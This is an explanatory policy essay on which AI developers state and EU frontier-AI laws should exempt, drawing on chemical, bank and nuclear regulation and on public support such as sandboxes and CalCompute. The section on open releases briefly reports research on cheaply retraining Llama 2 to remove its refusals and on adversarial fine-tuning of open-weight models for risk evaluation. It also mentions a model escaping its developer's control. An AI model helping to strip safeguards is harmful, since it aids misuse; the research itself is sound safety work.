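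| Nuclear power and materials | Having a reactor or radioactive material | Lower fees |
| New drugs | Selling a new drug | No fee for the first application |
| Food | Growing or processing food for sale | Exemption from many preventive rules |
| Banks | Being a bank, then total assets | Lighter supervision and capital rules |
| State AI laws | Training compute, then revenue | No safety framework, risk summaries or fines under the acts |

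### Did lighter rules help to sink Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, shows how an asset threshold can fail even in banking. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee in 2015 that banks like his posed little risk to the financial system and did not need the tougher rules. The bank's parent company then grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The bank invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

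Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure that the Fed published in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers and board first, for failing to manage basic risks. He also found that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and slow to make it fix the problems they found. He concluded that the looser rules after 2018, together with pressure on supervisors to be less assertive, had made supervision less effective.

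The best evidence that the rules mattered is the review's estimate that the bank would have fallen short of the earlier requirement for liquid assets (those a bank can quickly turn into cash) by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Trying to meet the requirement might have forced the bank to deal with its problems sooner. But the extra cash alone would not have covered a run in which customers tried to withdraw most of the deposits within two days.

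Tougher stress tests might not have helped much either. The Federal Reserve's main test in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, but the bank's losses came from a rise. Barr accepted that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though he thought they would have made the bank stronger. His report was not independent, since he favored tighter regulation and was judging his own agency. Lighter rules probably contributed to the collapse but were not its main cause.

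The timing of the bank's stress tests is more directly relevant to AI. Because the rules used average assets and gave banks time to adjust, the bank would not have faced its first full stress test until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets. The revenue test in the AI laws has a similar delay, and a successful lab can grow much faster than a bank.

The government also decided it had to protect all the depositors of SVB and of Signature Bank, which was about half SVB's size, to stop runs spreading to other banks. Both had less than $250 billion in assets. So even where size is a fairly good proxy for danger, regulators need to look at other signs too. At SVB, for example, about 94% of deposits were above the insured limit, which gave customers a strong reason to run.

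### Can training compute do the job of tonnes?

Critics of the revenue test would like AI law to resemble chemical law, with compute in place of tonnes. The comparison is weaker than it looks. An inspector can weigh chlorine, and an engineer can calculate how far a cloud of it would spread. According to the CSB, the EPA chose 5,000 pounds as its old threshold for explosives because that amount could produce a potentially lethal blast 100 meters away. Under a standard rule for explosions, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight W:

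distance = 100 meters × (W / 5,000 pounds)^(1/3).

Ammonium nitrate is weaker than most high explosives. If it had a third of their strength, the 30 tons (60,000 pounds) that exploded at West were equivalent to 20,000 pounds of high explosive, and the formula gives a distance of about 159 meters. The CSB measured the apartment complex at about 138 meters from the center of the blast. Anyone who knew what was in the warehouse could have used a map to work out years earlier that the complex was within that distance.

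No such formula converts 10^26 operations into a number of deaths. Compute roughly indicates how capable a model is, and capability roughly indicates how much harm somebody could do with it. The first relationship also changes over time, whereas ten tonnes of chlorine stay equally poisonous. Suppose that each year developers can reach the same capability with a third of the previous year's compute. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would need 10^26 in 2027 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028, so it would fall from three times the American threshold to a third of it without becoming any less dangerous.

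A thief can also copy a model's weights without limit, which isn't possible with a stolen tank of chlorine. Chemical regulators had a long record of accidents to learn from, including ammonium nitrate explosions in Germany in 1921 and Texas in 1947, listed by Moure-Eraso, that each killed about 500 people or more. American regulators still left the chemical off their main lists. AI regulators have no comparable record and will probably make more mistakes of this kind.

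These differences weaken the case for the compute test but give little support to the revenue test. A second test could exempt any harmless models that the compute test covers, but it would have to provide information about the model. Chemical law has tests like this. Under Seveso III, the European Commission can assess whether a listed substance could in practice cause a major accident and, if it could not, propose removing it from the law. The EPA's lowest program level works similarly for individual processes.

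Supporters of lighter rules could ask for the same treatment for AI, with fewer duties for a small lab whose model had passed credible tests for dangerous abilities. They would find it harder to justify a full exemption by pointing to farms and banks, because a farm's possible harm is limited by its sales and a bank's mostly by its assets. An AI developer's sales or assets partly limit the harm from misuse by customers, but not the harm from stolen weights or from a model that escapes its developer's control.

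Critics can fairly cite reactors and chemical tanks to argue that small developers should still have to assess their own models. But these examples don't show that 10^26 operations is the right threshold, or that every duty now imposed on large developers is worth its cost. Chemical regulators also had to spend time and money finding small operators. The Department of Homeland Security received more than 50,000 screening forms from chemical sites and, as of September 2015, had judged 3,182 sites to be high-risk. Yet it did not know that West Fertilizer had any ammonium nitrate until the explosion, because the company had never submitted its form.

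## Should universities, non-profits and open-source developers be exempt?

Some developers ask for lighter rules for reasons other than their size. Universities cite their research, non-profits their lack of shareholders, and open-source developers their practice of giving models away. All three arguments can apply to one project. In September 2025, two Swiss universities (EPFL and ETH Zurich) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model built with public money that anyone may download, change and use commercially. Legislators who wanted to exempt a model like this would have to choose which argument to rely on, because each would justify lifting different duties.

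### Research at universities

New York exempts academic research from its whole act. The final text, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. An exempt university does not have to report even a critical safety incident. The section also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's researchers, and does not limit that exemption to research.

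The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a version New York has since replaced, exempted accredited universities wherever they were. The final text would not exempt a New Jersey university that operated a frontier model in New York.

California's SB 53 has no exception for universities, as Morrison Foerster notes. Many universities have large revenues, and a research university with a hospital can take in several billion dollars a year from patients, tuition and grants. If one in California trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would probably have the full duties, while a start-up with the same model and no sales would have only the basic ones.

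The European exclusion depends on a model's purpose, not on who built it. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The July 2026 amendments kept this wording, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

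Companies and universities can both use these exclusions, but either would usually lose them by releasing its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model for download as putting it on the market. The Act probably covers Apertus, since people in Europe can download it and use it for business.

The European Act has no revenue test, but its research exclusions may still exempt a pre-revenue lab. A lab that trains a model above the Act's compute threshold and keeps it for its own research could argue that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission expects a provider to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. However, it defines a provider as somebody who puts a model on the market, which a secretive lab might not plan to do.

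artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* gives the reasons for the European exclusions, which are to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. There are practical reasons too. A university group usually has a small budget and no compliance staff, and it publishes its methods, so other scientists can find its mistakes.

But a model is just as dangerous when a university trains it as when a company does. Universities may also find it harder than companies to control who can copy a model, because they have many students and visiting researchers. Other safety laws cover universities for this reason. An American university needs a license to run a research reactor, although Congress told the regulator to regulate such reactors only as much as safety and security require. University laboratories that work with anthrax must register with the federal government,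 as company laboratories must.

A similar rule for AI could excuse academic researchers from publishing a safety framework but still require them to protect a frontier model's weights and report serious incidents. New York's exemption is broader than academic freedom requires, because reporting an incident does not stop anyone from doing research.

### Do universities train near the thresholds?

The New York exemption has little effect for now, because universities are probably far below the American compute threshold. The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations to train, about 7% of the American threshold but 67% of the European one.

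The team had access to far more computing power than most academics. It used up to 4,096 chips at a time on Alps, which ranked among the ten most powerful supercomputers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at the $2 hourly rental price used earlier. They estimate that 4,096 chips could repeat the training in about 90 days.

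At that rate, the same chips would reach the American threshold in

90 days × 10^26 / (6.74 × 10^24) ≈ 1,335 days,

or more than three and a half years. All 10,752 chips in Alps would need almost 17 months, even if they worked as efficiently together as the smaller group did. A university is unlikely to get a national supercomputer to itself for that long.

The European threshold is much easier to reach than the American one. The 4,096 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about 134 days, so a slightly larger successor to Apertus could be presumed to pose systemic risk. The American threshold may also become reachable if chips keep improving. If a fixed budget buys 1.65 times as much computation each year, as in the forecast used earlier, the money that trained Apertus would pay for 10^26 operations after a little over five years.

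Apertus is a single model from 2025 and cannot represent every university. A company could also donate a large amount of computing time to a university. But the figures suggest that if the American laws applied to academic developers, it could be several years before many of them had any duties.

### When a company takes over a university's model

A research exemption could become a loophole if companies can acquire the finished models. Suppose a New York university trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations as academic research, then sells it to a start-up. The sale is hard to describe as research, so the university's exemption probably wouldn't cover it. But the start-up would now control the model and might have no duties.

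The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A start-up that only runs a university's model does not meet that definition. If the start-up trains the model further, the state could argue that it has become a frontier developer, since the compute count includes the original run and later fine-tuning. The start-up could reply that it fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained.

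New York's earlier text addressed this problem by making a buyer that received full intellectual property rights the large developer, with all the duties. The final definitions omit this clause. The clause was also easy to avoid, because it applied only if the seller kept none of the rights, so a university could have avoided it by keeping a small share. A better rule would give the duties to whoever controls the model's further training and release, whether they bought or licensed it.

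Under European Union rules, the Commission says, people who modify a model become providers of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For Apertus, a third is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. At a million billion operations per second per chip, that would take about 620,000 chip-hours and cost $1.2 million. Even then, the new provider has to document only its changes and the data it added.

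### Non-profits

None of the provisions discussed so far exempts a developer for being a non-profit. New York's definition of a "person" includes any nongovernmental organization, so a charity that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer.

Supporters of an exemption could argue that a non-profit has no shareholders pressing it to release a model early, and that every dollar it spends on compliance comes out of its charitable work. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its models with their training data and code. By the usual rule of thumb, training its OLMo 2 32B model of March 2025 took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the American threshold. Imposing full duties on such a group would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but the compute test already excludes it without a special exemption.

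OpenAI's history is the clearest reason not to exempt non-profits above the threshold. It began as a non-profit in December 2015. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to release in full for fear of misuse. A month later, it set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The non-profit's board still controlled that company when it released GPT-4 in 2023. After a reorganization in October 2025, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

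This history supports part of the case for leniency, since OpenAI decided that donations would not pay for the most advanced models. But it also shows that a developer's legal form is a poor guide to its models. A law that exempted any developer under non-profit control could have exempted the company with the most capable public model in the world. If the law exempted only the charity itself, companies would have a reason to pay a friendly charity to train their models.

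### Do donations count as revenue?

A non-profit may have plenty of money but no sales, so whether the revenue test covers it depends on whether grants and donations count. New York's act does not define "gross revenues". American charities normally report donations as revenue in their accounts and tax returns, which suggests that donations would count. But a court could decide that the legislators meant only business income, since they aimed to spare small companies.

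If donations count as revenue, the test treats a charity more strictly than a start-up with the same amount of money. Suppose each receives $600 million in 2027 to train similar frontier models. The charity gets its money from donors, so it has $600 million in revenue and must meet the full duties in 2028. The start-up gets its money by selling shares, and accountants do not treat the proceeds as revenue, so it has only the basic duties.

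Timing could also be a problem, because under American accounting rules a charity usually records an unconditional promise of money as revenue when the donor makes it. If a donor promised $600 million over three years, most of the revenue would appear in the first year, and the charity could drop out of the full duties just as it spent the money on training. A regulator could fix this by counting donations when the charity receives or spends them. The rulemaking section of New York's act may let the office that runs the law settle the definition of revenue.

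### What open-source developers owe

Open source usually means publishing more than a model's weights. Fully open projects such as Apertus also publish their training code and the means to rebuild their data. Releasing only the weights raises a similar legal question, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

The European Union gives open-source developers a partial exemption. Under Article 53(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, they need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documents to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a license that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for access. Qualifying developers must still have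 a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

This relief ends if a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, even if it gives the model away. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it is open source. Its developer can try to persuade the Commission that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. By the earlier estimates, Apertus narrowly qualifies for the relief, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro probably does not.

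Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's final act exempts open-source developers. Under both laws, a developer that publishes its weights has the same duties as one with the same compute and revenue that sells access. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing the weights of a frontier model requires at least the basic transparency report.

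### The case for relief

Publishing a model lets safety researchers study its internal workings, test it in ways that a company might forbid, and repeat each other's experiments. Free models also give customers an alternative when a large company raises its prices. The developer cannot see what people do with their own copies, so it would be unfair to punish the developer for failing to monitor that use.

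There is a good case for the European relief from paperwork for open-source developers, because a developer that has published its architecture and instructions has already supplied much of what the documents would contain. The case for relief from safety testing is weaker. Published weights do not show how much a model would help somebody make a weapon. Outsiders can test for that only after the release, when it is too late to withdraw the model if they find a serious danger.

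Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model so that it rarely refused harmful requests. That model was too weak to be very dangerous, but when retraining is this cheap, refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. A developer that keeps its weights private can close an attacker's account or add a new filter.

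### How much risk does an open release add?

People who study this question try to estimate the marginal risk of a release, which is the extra risk compared with a world in which the developer had kept its weights private. If p₀ is the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the release and p₁ is the probability with it, the marginal risk is

p₁ − p₀.

A new model adds almost no risk if it only helps people do what they could already do with a search engine or an older downloadable model, even if its answers look alarming.

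Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained them, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking. The retrained version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a large advance on them.

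This is useful evidence, though OpenAI was judging its own product and no real attacker took part. The comparison with open-weight models is more relevant than the one with o3, because a criminal who wants to use o3 has to get past OpenAI's safeguards. But comparing each new release only with earlier open-weight models can hide how the risk accumulates. If each release makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet after five releases the attacker is about two and a half times as likely to succeed (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5).

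Some safeguards may survive release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge by itself.

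The 2026 evidence is mainly about capability. V4 Pro trailed the best American models in CAISI's tests, so its release probably gave little new capability to anyone who could already use those models freely. It may have given more to people whom those models' safeguards would have stopped. CAISI did not retrain V4 Pro to look for its most dangerous abilities, though OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss, so CAISI's results leave the marginal risk uncertain.

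The evidence does not support exempting the most capable open models, because a developer can learn how much risk a release would add only by testing the model before releasing it. Most open models are well below the frontier, and the evidence does not justify treating every open release as a catastrophe.

### Which duties can a small open developer meet?

A small developer controls its model until it publishes the weights, so most useful duties should apply before release. The table shows how the main duties in New York's act, and two kinds of control that companies use on their own services, would apply to a developer whose users run the model themselves.

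| Duty or control | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Assess dangerous abilities | Yes, including in a version retrained to remove refusals | Only to inform decisions about later models |
| Reduce the risk | Yes, by filtering training data or delaying release | Very little; people can ignore an update |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | No longer relevant; the act covers only unreleased weights |
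| Publish a transparency report | Yes | The developer can correct it |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Only those the developer learns about |
| Monitor users and block accounts | Not applicable | Only on the developer's own service |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, by not releasing it | No |

Apertus shows that an academic team can do some of this work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues manually tested the model for dangers including help with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and reported finding nothing serious enough to delay its release. They also set up a public page where people can report harmful answers. Such tests suit a model far below the frontier, but the developer of a much more capable one would also need to test what happens after somebody retrains it.

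New York's earlier text would have suited open releases well in this respect. It required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The final act requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk and review their safeguards when deciding on a release, but it omits the ban.

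The incident-reporting rules already place a fairly light burden on open developers. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe it has, so a developer does not break the law by failing to report something it could not have known about. Members of the public can also file reports, which helps when people outside the project are the first to see a problem.

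But the definition of an incident fits open models badly. It includes "unauthorized" access to a model's weights, or modification of them, that leads to death or injury. If an open license lets anyone modify the weights, a person who removes the safeguards and hurts somebody may not have made an unauthorized modification. The developer would still have to report a harm large enough to count as a catastrophe, or a deadly loss of control, but it might not have to report a smaller attack that gave warning of worse ones. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to report any death or serious injury if they learn that a modified copy of their model contributed materially to it.

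## Can public support replace an exemption?

A government worried about the cost of a safety duty can do or pay for some of the work instead of exempting small labs. Drug and nuclear regulators do something similar when they charge small firms lower fees without relaxing the safety standard. For AI developers, the options include supervised testing, public computing power, standard forms and free evaluations. These could make paperwork and routine testing much cheaper, but they would reduce security costs far less, and some have barely started.

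Some kinds of support reduce the total cost of compliance, while others only move it to taxpayers. A template reduces it, because one group of experts does work that every lab would otherwise repeat. If a template costs T to write and saves each of n labs an amount c, it is worth writing when

nc > T.

A template that costs $1 million and saves each lab $100,000 has to help more than ten labs to save more than it costs. There may be fewer small frontier developers than that for some years, so a shared template would save less here than it would among thousands of restaurants. But the small number makes direct payment affordable. At the $3 million a year in compliance costs assumed earlier, a state could cover ten small frontier developers for $30 million a year, about half the price of one training run of 10^26 operations.

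### Testing under a regulator's supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Articles 57 to 62 of the European Union's AI Act provide for such sandboxes. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority explains what the law requires. At the end, the authority writes a report that the firm can use as evidence of compliance. Small firms normally get in free and have priority. The authorities cannot fine a firm under the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, though it must still pay for any damage to others. The scheme therefore lowers the cost of legal advice and the risk of being fined for an honest mistake.

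The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliamentary Research Service, reports that only Spain had one in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had accepted 12 AI systems.

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. They also let the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, open an EU-wide sandbox, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Small and mid-sized companies will have priority there. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade group for small developers, welcomed the extra room for testing, but only "assuming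 the sandbox delivers on accessibility."

National sandboxes would probably do little for a frontier lab, even if every country had one. The systems in Spain's sandbox are "high-risk", a legal category that includes software for recruitment and credit scoring. Developers of models with systemic risk have separate duties, which the AI Office enforces. A national official who can help a start-up document a hiring tool may know nothing about protecting model weights from spies. The EU-level sandbox could be more useful because its staff would work for the AI Office.

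### What the British sandbox achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 and at first admitted firms in batches. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used these staggered entry dates to estimate the sandbox's effect on financial technology start-ups.

The method compares the change in firms' funding after they enter the sandbox with the change over the same period at firms that have not entered. Suppose average funding rises from £1 million to £1.30 million at the firms that enter, and from £1 million to £1.13 million at the others. The second increase is probably what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the sandbox is the gap between £1.13 million and £1.30 million, an increase of about 15%.

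Cornelli and colleagues found an effect of the same size on the capital firms raised. Entering the sandbox increased a firm's probability of raising any capital by 50%, so a firm with a 20% chance would have had about a 30% chance. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

Staggered dates remove bias from permanent differences between firms, but bias can remain if a firm applies just as its product is ready to launch, when investors would have become more interested anyway.

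Funding, survival and patents are good for the firm, but they don't measure harm to its customers. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that investors know less than the founders about a new financial product and are unsure how regulators will treat it. Admission to the sandbox can reassure them on both points without making the product any safer. It could even do harm if customers took it as official approval.

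The funding gain may not carry over to frontier AI. A new British payments company usually needs the regulator's permission to operate, so investors value early contact with the regulator. But the three American state laws don't require permission to release a model. The pre-revenue labs that worry critics of the exemption also already have plenty of money.

### Public computing power

California's SB 53 included a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A 14-member consortium was to design it and send the legislature a report by January 1, 2027, covering its cost, possible funding and who could use it. But under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the CalCompute section takes effect only once the state appropriates money for it.

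The state has not funded CalCompute, and the project has no computers. In April 2026, legislative staff recommended approving one permanent post and $360,000 for temporary help so that the Department of Technology could review SB 53's definitions, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), but the agenda had no item for CalCompute. After the May budget revision left the project out, an independent group formed a consortium with the state agency's approval, as StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports. The group's volunteers are studying what the state needs and still plan to finish their report by January 1.

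In November, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to outside auditors. This would probably raise little. If ten developers each paid $2 million for an audit, a 10% surcharge would bring in $2 million a year, enough to rent a million chip-hours at $2 each. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive for small labs unless the state exempted them from it.

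The federal equivalent, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), has run as a pilot since January 2024. It has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners but has no permanent status in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), to run it. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the award pays for operations and coordination, not for research or new machines.

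By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and technical help. Start-ups can apply for free computing time in set amounts, and larger grants go through a longer review.

| Public resource | Budget or capacity | Compared with a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None yet | Nothing |
| NAIRR operations center | $35 million over five years, for operations | No chips |
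| Independent AI network for California's community colleges | $21 million requested for 2027 | Would rent about 38% of the chip-hours |
| A mid-sized AI factory grant | Up to 50,000 chip-hours | 0.2% of the chip-hours |
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 chips | About 48 days on the whole machine at top speed |

California's community colleges don't plan to train a frontier model. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) explains that colleges build their AI systems on open-weight models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. The JUPITER supercomputer could handle the training run, but chips rarely work at top speed. At 40% of top speed, the run would take about four months, and other scientists couldn't use the machine during that time.

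These programs are therefore unlikely to produce many frontier developers soon, though a larger program could. Suppose a start-up can afford a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations, and a public grant adds 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the American threshold. If the start-up has no revenue, California would have helped pay for a frontier model without requiring a plan for its dangers.

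A public agency could avoid this by attaching conditions to the grant. Anyone requesting a very large amount of computing time would have to write a safety framework, test the model and keep the weights in a secure facility. The agency could cut off access if the developer broke the contract. This would give the state some leverage over small developers, whom it cannot fine under SB 53.

Public computing power lowers the cost of compliance when a lab or an outside researcher uses it for safety tests. Cheaper training does not directly lower that cost, because training a model is not a compliance duty. According to StateScoop, the governor's advisers want CalCompute to help independent researchers test advanced systems and look for security problems.

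### Standard forms

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form. Developers fill in facts such as the model's size, its licenses, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The form marks which facts go to regulators and which go to companies building on the model. It saves each developer from having to interpret the AI Act's documentation rules for itself.

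The Act's preamble also calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, and the Code's safety chapter lets them ask the AI Office for help with some of its requirements. But besides limiting staff, the EU's usual definition of such a firm requires only that it have either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A lab with 50 employees, no sales and billions in the bank could well qualify. This matters less in a support scheme than in an exemption, because the rich company only gets some help it didn't need.

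Incident reports are even easier to standardize. A report to California's system must include only four things, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Someone could complete this in an afternoon. The governor's advisers want to cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A small lab would then need someone available on weekends, but the form would stay the same length.

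A safety framework is harder to standardize. California lists ten topics for one, including how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, responds to incidents and protects unreleased weights. A template could supply sensible wording for all ten, and a small lab could copy another company's published thresholds. But the lab would still have to test its own model against those thresholds and decide what to do if the model crossed one.

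### Free evaluations

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test advanced models, usually under voluntary agreements, and do not seem to charge developers. Britain's AI Security Institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so labs can run many standard evaluations without first building the tools.

Free government testing is especially useful for checking whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. Publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so small labs cannot download the best questions. A government can employ people with security clearances to write the questions, then use those questions to test every developer's models.

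No lab has a right to such a test, though, and the institutes have understandably concentrated on the leading developers. A new program could reserve places for small labs, but a long wait might cost a lab more than hiring a private evaluator. Evaluators also need enough access to find out what the model can do after somebody removes its safeguards, and that work takes much longer than asking it a set of questions.

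### Which duties stay expensive?

| Duty | How far support can lower the cost | What the lab still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A lot, through a standard form | Keep accurate records |
| Incident reporting | A lot, through a short form and a helpline | Notice the incident |
| Standard evaluations | A lot, through free tools and government testing | Give access and act on the results |
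| Outside audits | The public can pay, but the work remains | Give the auditor staff time and records |
| Safety staff | A little, through training and shared advice | Employ people with authority to delay a release |
| Securing model weights | A little, through secure public or commercial facilities | Control its own staff, code and computers |

Security is expensive because a lab has to maintain it all the time. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 kinds of attack, and a template cannot block any of them. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and most people work about 40. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, half of the $3 million assumed for the full set of duties.

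Several labs could share a monitoring company or rent space in one secure data center. This would lower the cost for each lab, but a single break-in might expose all their models. It also would not stop an employee from stealing the weights.

If a lab cannot afford to secure a dangerous model even with public support, an exemption would leave the model poorly guarded. The lab should let a better-protected company host the model, or not train it. This could reduce competition, but the public would otherwise bear the risk of theft.

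Audits fall between paperwork and security, because a subsidy helps the lab pay for an audit but does not create more auditors or shorten the audit. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems. His advisers later recommended that the state consider assigning these evaluations itself, since an auditor who depends on a lab for future work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs, CalMatters reports. Assignment might also help small developers, because the largest companies could no longer pay to go first.

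### Who should get the help?

A state that paid small labs' compliance bills could bring back the bunching problem. Suppose a lab received $3 million a year until its revenue passed $500 million. If each extra dollar of sales brought 20 cents of profit, the lab would need another $15 million in sales to replace the subsidy, so it might keep its revenue just below the threshold.

The state could avoid the sudden loss by reducing the payment gradually. If the payment fell from $3 million at $200 million in revenue to nothing at $500 million, the lab would lose one cent of support for each extra dollar of sales. The state should also consider how much cash a lab has. Paying compliance costs for Safe Superintelligence, which has reportedly raised about $8 billion, would waste public money.

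### Late help and copied answers

The strongest practical objection to relying on public support is that duties tend to take effect before help is available. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and 14 months later CalCompute had no budget. In Europe, the delayed sandboxes are due on August 2, 2027, and the postponed duties for many high-risk systems begin on December 2, according to ACT. A start-up that entered a sandbox the day it opened would have four months to learn what it needed before those duties began.

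Delaying the duties until public support exists would be risky, because a legislature could then suspend a safety rule just by failing to fund that support. Reimbursement would work better. The developer would hire an evaluator when the duty began and send the bill to the state, which could pay even if its own testing program opened late. A developer that can pay for a large training run can usually wait a few months to be reimbursed.

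Templates have a different weakness because a lab may copy the approved answers without thinking about its own model. West Fertilizer filed the hazard review that the EPA required, but the review mentioned earthquakes and not fire. Labs that use the same form may also all overlook the same danger. California's large developers face fines for departing from their own frameworks, so vague template wording would appeal to them because it is hard to violate.

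Better forms would reduce this problem. A lab can easily copy and sign a ready-made paragraph saying that it tests for biological risks. Requiring the test's name, date and score, and the name of the person who judged the score acceptable, would make the form only slightly longer but much harder to complete without doing the work.

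## Which trigger would catch heavily funded labs and spare small ones?

Subsidies and standard forms can make a safety duty cheaper to meet, but legislators still have to decide which developers it applies to. The three state laws use revenue as the trigger, so labs with billions of dollars in funding but no sales fall outside the full duties. Most of the federal proposals made since July 2025 also use a developer's spending on AI. Some cover a developer that passes either a revenue test or a spending test, so they can reach a lab with no revenue. One imposes its heavier duties only on developers that pass both tests, which exempts labs without revenue from those duties.

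### The case for a spending test

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large companies instead of particular models or uses. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The text has no compute or revenue test.

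They accept that many laws use proxies, but argue that training compute is a weak one and is getting weaker. No research had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and most supporters of SB 1047 treated the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute also excludes the extra computing power that reasoning models use to answer questions.

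Training compute has also become harder to count. Post-training used to take about 1% of the total, but by mid-2025 people in the industry were estimating 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it uses to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run that crashed, or to keep training a model after release. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate training data would pass the American threshold only if generating the data counts. States could answer these questions differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

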